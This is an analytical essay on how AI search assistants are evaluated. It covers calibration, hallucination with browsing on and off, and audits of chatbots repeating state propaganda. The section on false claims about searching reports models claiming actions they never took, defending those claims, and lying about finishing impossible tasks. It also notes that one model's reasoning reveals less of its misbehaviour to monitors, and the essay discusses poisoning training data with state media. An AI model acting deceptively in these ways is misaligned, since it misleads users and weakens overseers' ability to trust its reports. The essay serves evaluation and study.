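| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.132 |

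Haiku's figure is slightly over the limit, but the other three are far above it. Either the models stated low confidence in many right answers, which would be underconfidence, or the calculation contains an error.

Kale's other measure has the same problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). GPT-5-mini's reported score is 0.31, but its wrong answers could add at most 0.154 to that, even if it had been completely certain of all of them. The rest would have to come from right answers, and if the model had stated the same confidence in each of those, that confidence could have been no higher than about 57%. It is hard to believe that a model would be certain when wrong and doubtful when right. Perhaps Kale calculated the scores only for questions where the model searched, which would raise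 the limits, but all four Brier scores would still be too high.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the revision. It dates the experiments to August 2026, yet the accuracies for GPT-5-mini and Haiku are identical to those in the 2025 version. It also swaps the two models' outcome tables, so the one with 218 questions right both times, previously labelled Haiku, is now labelled GPT-5-mini. The new labels fit Haiku's overall accuracy and remove the puzzling improvement on questions where it hadn't searched. Under these labels, of the 505 questions Haiku got right after a search, it could have answered 210 (42%) closed-book. GPT-5-mini's figures still don't quite add up.

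Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three versions: without tools, with a prompt that let it search, and after training to use search. They compared confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong. On one set of questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.901 with prompted search and 0.948 after search training. On another set, it rose from 0.859 to 0.911 and 0.967. When they instead gave the model a tool for running code on mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell.

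Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools. Search results are noisy, while code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake. That is plausible, but the subjects and training also differed between the two tools.

The measure leaves out right answers, so it can't show whether calibration got worse overall. The trained search agent was more confident in its mistakes, but it also made fewer of them. On the first set of questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% with trained search. If the model's confidence without tools averaged about 0.88 across all its answers, that confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 percentage points. Even if the trained agent had been completely certain of every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 57 points. On the second set, the same estimate gives a gap of about 67 points without tools and 69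 with trained search, almost no change.

Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues had agents state a confidence *q* with every answer and gave them a reward of

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive. Confidence raises the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0, so an agent can't do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. Their calibration training cut ECE by up to 68%, with accuracy about the same under the best settings.

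Studies of other tasks have found different effects of search. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that it improved forecasts about economics and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics, science and technology, or made them worse. It also cites a 2025 study by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. Agents are also overconfident in tasks other than search. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate under all three methods tested, perhaps because an agent that has chosen an action tends to justify it. The confidence scores were still useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right.

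### How search hides guessing

A model that makes up answers when it doesn't know them will look much better with search, because it has to guess less often. OpenAI measured this in the GPT-5 system card by giving models the same prompts with browsing on and off. The prompts, from two public test sets, ask for biographies or detailed explanations. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table shows the share of false claims for GPT-5's reasoning model and for o3, from *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

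| Prompts | GPT-5, browsing off | GPT-5, browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

On biographies, the models are 20 points apart with browsing off and fewer than five apart with it on. An evaluator who saw only the results with browsing could miss that o3 got nearly a quarter of its claims wrong when it relied on memory. This matters because, as OpenAI points out, ChatGPT browses by default but many API requests don't use browsing.

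Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar closed-book accuracy on SimpleQA, at 24% and 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%.

Let *u* be the share of questions a model can't answer correctly and *g* the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Its error rate is then

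$$e = u\,g$$

For o4-mini, *g* is 75/76, or 99%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, it is 26/78, or 33%. If search cut *u* to 5% for both models and left *g* unchanged, their error rates would be about 5% and 1.7%. That difference would be easy to miss in a table of scores, even though o4-mini would still make up an answer almost every time it lacked one.

In reality *g* may change too, since some models decline far more often when a search finds nothing useful. The best test of guessing with search on therefore uses questions that search can't answer, such as who founded a company that doesn't exist.

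Artificial Analysis publishes a closed-book version of *g*, called the hallucination rate, for its AA-Omniscience test. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers that were wrong, partly wrong or refused. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now shows two Gemini 4 models with the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but its accuracy and net score imply a rate of more than 50%. A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions, has the second-lowest rate, 8%.

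Search can also narrow the gap between a cautious model and a bolder one. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on Google's factuality tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% closed-book and 73.2% on the search questions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. The gap shrinks from 46 points to 11, although the two parts use different questions. Claude probably declined many of the closed-book questions it didn't get right, since other Claude models often decline such questions.

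Newer system cards make this comparison harder. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with browsing on, GPT-5.2's reasoning model made errors in fewer than 1% of its claims in five subject areas. Rates that low make it hard to tell a careful model from one that rarely has to guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged errors, but its hallucinations section doesn't mention whether browsing was on.

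That omission could matter as much as the reported improvement. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI attributed such changes in general to differences in the model version, scaffold and test run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of test items. For comparison, turning browsing on lowered GPT-5's rate by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

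### False claims about searching

If an assistant writes "I checked UEFA's website", an evaluator with a complete log of its actions can test the claim without knowing what the assistant believes. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code on a laptop outside ChatGPT, and defended these claims when users questioned them.

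OpenAI now tests for this by asking questions that need browsing after disabling the browser or making it return errors. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning model. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so the improvement may not extend to tasks that look less like the training. The later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did only slightly better, at 9.4% and 9.1% on a similar test.

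Newer models have sometimes done worse on related tests. GPT-5.2's deception rate on coding tasks designed to be impossible was 25.6%, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1, although OpenAI considers some of these cases harmless. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Strict answer formats can also produce false claims. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 still answered 88.8% of the time if the prompt set strict output requirements, such as replying only with an integer, and 54% of the time if it didn't. A search test that accepts only a name or a number has the same flaw, because the model can't report that the search failed.

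In the latest version of the broken-search test, OpenAI counts how often a model fails to mention in its final message that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so users of those products should see fewer failures. A model can fail this test without inventing a search, and the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier deception rates.

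Rates from real use are lower but harder to interpret. Using monitors that read the model's reasoning, OpenAI found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses in production traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. These figures include invented facts and overconfident answers as well as lies about which tools the model ran or what they returned. According to the Astra system card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so the same kind of monitor might miss more deception in Astra.

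An incomplete log can make a true claim look false. An assistant that writes "I searched and found nothing" will seem to be lying if the provider left that search out of the log. Evaluators can avoid this problem by deliberately breaking the search tool, because they then know that no search succeeded. It also helps to ask about both facts from last week and facts the model knows well. Any specific answer about last week is probably invented. The model can answer the familiar questions correctly from memory, so the test there is whether it admits that it didn't look the answer up.

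## What public audits of assistants can attribute

Fact-checkers, newsrooms and academics also test assistants, usually with search switched on, as the public uses them. This is the right set-up for finding out what users read, but it is much less suited to explaining why an answer was wrong. Audits often offer an explanation anyway, and press coverage can then present it as a finding.

### The dispute over Russia's Pravda network

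The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. It published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024, although hardly anyone seems to read them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 of the network's false claims in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and with a prompt designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

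Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet, wrote that Pravda articles had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard's report opens by describing an attack on "retrieved data" but later also discusses the saturation of training data, so the confusion is understandable.

Some of the evidence clearly points to search. One chatbot repeated a claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results about two weeks later. No developer is likely to have trained a model on that article and released it in that time, so the chatbot almost certainly retrieved the article.

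The percentages work out to 151 false answers. Only 56 answers of any kind linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those were debunks, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. The rest of these answers may have come from uncited Pravda pages, the outlets that Pravda copies, the model's weights, or the wording of the question.

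Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as a different explanation. A *data void* is a topic on which a search finds few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions, often about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if Pravda had seeded the chatbots, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of question.

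This is reasonable evidence about why chatbots cite Pravda, but it doesn't rule out seeded training data. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim, so the other 17 need another explanation. Gemini gave about 14 of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

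Data voids and deliberate seeding are also compatible explanations, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes both as causes of chatbot errors, and NewsGuard's own co-chief executive has blamed voids too (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*).

The gap between 33% and 5% doesn't settle the matter, because the two audits differed in scoring and prompts. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat, and a third of its prompts were attempts to produce misinformation. The wording differed even for questions on the same topic. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", though he hadn't banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no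 Pravda citations for that question. The neutral wording may explain the difference, as may fact-checks published between the two audits. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally tried the Truth Social and effigy claims that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A test of chatbots can show whether a false claim reached the answer through the model's weights or through search, but not whether anyone planted the claim deliberately.

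An evaluator could test whether false claims come from a model's training or from search by using a dated model version through an API and choosing claims old enough to be in its training data. Asking the same questions with search off and on would show how often the model repeats the claims from its weights and how much search adds. A third run with Pravda's sites blocked would show how much of that increase depends on them. The evaluator could then supply a reliable page about each claim to test whether filling the gap in coverage corrects the answer.

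Leading questions need one more control, because a model may accept almost any false premise. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in BBC stories and asked four models about the altered versions. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The researchers invented the false details themselves, so no propaganda network caused these errors.

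The evaluator should therefore also invent false claims that resemble Pravda's but appear nowhere online. If a model without tools repeats Pravda's claims at a rate $r_P$ and the invented ones at a rate $r_I$, the effect of training is roughly

$$T = r_P - r_I$$

If a model repeats 30% of Pravda's claims and 28% of the invented ones, it is mostly repeating claims because they appear in the question. Even a large *T* would not prove that the Pravda network was responsible, because it copies its claims from older sources such as Russian state media.

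Pravda had little opportunity to affect training by early 2025, at least through Common Crawl, the main public source of web text and an archive that many developers train on. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched the archive and found that it held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Newer models may therefore have learned far more from Pravda than the ones NewsGuard tested.

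But archiving a page doesn't guarantee that a model learns it. DFRLab gave an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The same method failed for another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't usefully test for Pravda because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data.

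The evidence that training has an effect is much stronger for Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text matching state-coordinated media in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training collection. They then trained Llama-2-13b further on such text. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Because the researchers controlled what they added, this experiment can support a causal claim about that model. For commercial models, they had to rely on indirect signs, such as more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. They acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their studies could prove the claim alone.

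### Whether search made chatbots less accurate

In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard blamed web search for a rise in false answers. The company argued that chatbots which once declined to discuss recent news now searched for it and relied on bad sources. The last row of the table is 100% minus the two published figures.

| Answers | August 2024 | August 2025 |
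|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no verdict | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones because they stopped declining questions. Out of every 100 questions, they had previously declined 31 and answered 18 falsely, so 26% of the answers they gave (18 of 69) were false. That error rate rose to 35% when they answered every question. If it had stayed at 26%, answering every question would have raised the share of false answers from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. The other half may only mean that the questions the chatbots used to decline were harder. If they did as well as before on the other 69, they got 17 of the 31 newly answered questions wrong.

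Search is a plausible reason for the change, since a chatbot that can look up the news can answer questions it would otherwise decline. But developers also released new models that year and may have trained them to decline less often. The March 2025 audit also fits poorly with a simple trade-off between declining and giving false answers. Between March and August, answers without a verdict fell from 18% to zero, but false answers rose by only about one percentage point. This comparison is rough because the March audit covered only Pravda's claims. Running the same questions on the same day with search on and off would have tested NewsGuard's explanation directly.

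NewsGuard publishes only combined results for the chatbots it audits. It explains in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it does this because the problem affects the whole industry. That may be fair to the companies, but it makes the cause of errors harder to find. With separate scores for each chatbot, outsiders could have checked whether errors rose when a particular product added search.

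### Chatbots and search engines on the same questions

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR compared six chatbots with four search engines. They asked about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran twice, once neutrally and once as if the claim were true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*, reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%) failed completely.

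These rates depend heavily on the scoring rules. About 33 more chatbot answers were neither debunks nor complete failures, and NPR left them out of the comparison. In one of them, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and expressed doubt about it in the sixth paragraph. The rules were also lenient to search engines. A page of results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the claim, even if every other link did. A page with no relevant links apparently didn't count as a failure either, though it is the clearest case of a data void.

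The design also can't show why the chatbots did better, because all six had web access and NPR didn't test them without it. Some models may have learned in training that the oldest claims, from December 2025, were false, but the newest claims were too recent for that. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled in June, every chatbot rejected the premise. They may have found reports of the attack, recognised a familiar kind of propaganda, or both.

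NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been little else to find on those questions (a data void). Abu-Fadel describes a similar result from Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and others. Models rejected 93% of false claims that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of other false claims. That fits the data-void explanation, but fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which models may handle better anyway. A fact-check can also help either as a search result or as training text.

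### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. None of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated facts as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A model's answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases.

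An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have changed because the search found different pages, because the company updated the product, or because the model picks its words partly at random. Randomness alone can produce many such changes, as it can in a paired test. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of being wrong one day and right the next. Ten weeks contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so about six such corrections would be expected even if neither the product nor the web had changed.

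The April 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues gives some idea of how much answers vary within a day. On average, two instances of Gemini differed 17% of the time in whether their answers supported a false claim. The figure was 3% to 4% for each of the other chatbots. Product updates are unlikely to explain much of this variation, but the instances may have received different search results.

Asking each question several times a day would separate most of these cases. If right and wrong answers both appear every day, the model is probably unreliable on that question. If all the answers switch on the same day and stay that way, a product update or a new web page is the more likely cause. The evaluator can then give the current version of the product the old pages. If the product still gives the new answer, the pages didn't cause the switch.

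In a different test, Full Fact had better evidence of what changed. It asked chatbots about false stories, published its own fact-checks, and asked again. Grok and one Gemini model then used the fact-checks to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated. Two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly. Search very probably explains the two corrections, because the charity knew when its page had appeared and could see it in the new answers.

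### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Google's AI Overviews are the summaries that appear above some search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They had one of xAI's Grok models split these into 98,020 claims and check each against all the pages the overview cited. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of claims, no page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other.

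The 11% rate of unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers couldn't read social media and video pages, and many of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The true rate could be even lower, because some pages changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims about climate and weather matched the cited pages, mainly because forecasts had been updated by the time the crawler arrived.

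An unsupported claim may have come from a page or data feed that the overview didn't cite, rather than from the model's weights. Google feeds live data into overviews, and it told NPR that they can draw on several related searches. The researchers also didn't check whether the claims were true, so an unsupported claim may be correct and a supported one may repeat a page's mistake.

The choice of method can greatly change the result. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in overviews for health searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of 3,474 overviews on medical questions, estimates that about 57% of the statements it could score had support, plus or minus nearly 12 points. That study checked only statements with their own citation, and only against the text cited for them, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. The questions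 and the checking software also differed, so the two figures don't show that overviews are worse on medical questions.

### Failed searches and failed reading

The daily-news audit by Suzgun and colleagues goes furthest in separating causes. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six languages and put them to six models with search on. The models answered 88.1% correctly. When they then repeated the US and Canadian questions with search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

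It may seem odd that models could answer more than half of the questions about events after their training ended. Each question had five options, so guessing gives 20%. If a model worked out a share *k* of the answers and guessed the rest, an accuracy of 57% would mean

$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.57$$

and *k* would be about 46%. The models can't have memorised these events, so they probably inferred many answers from older knowledge or from the way the options were written. Without options to choose from, accuracy in a one-day test with search on fell from 87% to about 71%.

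Three models, one of which had also taken the test, sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Answer in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| Model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| Other mistakes in using the evidence, such as misreading a page | 11.1% |

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models nearly always answer correctly once they find the right source. The figures support this, with some allowance for errors in the labels. Excluding format errors, the models made 289 mistakes after apparently finding the evidence, compared with 11,103 right answers. Even if half of those right answers didn't rely on a source, the success rate with the right source would still be about 95%.

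The labels are less certain. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and on 9.4% each gave a different label. Providers don't disclose the page text that their models receive, so the judges presumably had to infer what each search had found from the answers and citations. A search may also have failed because the model wrote a poor query.

The test's location may have affected one of its main findings. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and at least 89% in every other language, and models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers blame search systems that favour English. But they sent every question from servers in the United States, where a search engine may return more English pages than it would in India. They also used APIs, so users of the apps may get different results.

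An earlier audit shows how hard it is to tell from a correct answer how a tool got it. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. The tools often gave wrong answers instead of declining, and some invented links. The Tow Center also reported that several seemed to bypass publishers' instructions to stay off their sites. But a tool can identify a blocked article without visiting the publisher's site, because the text may be in its training data or on another site, and the audit found tools citing syndicated and copied versions. The publisher's server records would be much better evidence of a visit.

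### What an audit should record

Some evidence about the cause of an answer disappears within hours, so auditors need to save it when they run the test, even if they only want to measure accuracy.

| What to save | What it can help to establish later |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of every question | Whether the error came from accepting a false premise |
| Several answers to each question from the same day | How much the answers vary by chance |
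| The search log, citations and copies of the cited pages | Whether a page contained the error |
| Ordinary search results for the same question | Whether reliable pages were available |
| Closed-book answers from a dated model | Whether the weights could have produced the error |
| The product, plan, location and memory settings | Whether a later test used the same set-up |

Auditors should publish these records for each answer and each chatbot, after removing anything private. If NewsGuard had done so in March 2025, others could have checked how many of the 151 false answers came from chatbots without search, and how many came from prompts designed to produce misinformation.

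Auditors also have reason to keep some questions secret. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. A later test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the companies had fixed only those answers, so auditors need questions the companies have never seen to check whether the products have improved more generally.
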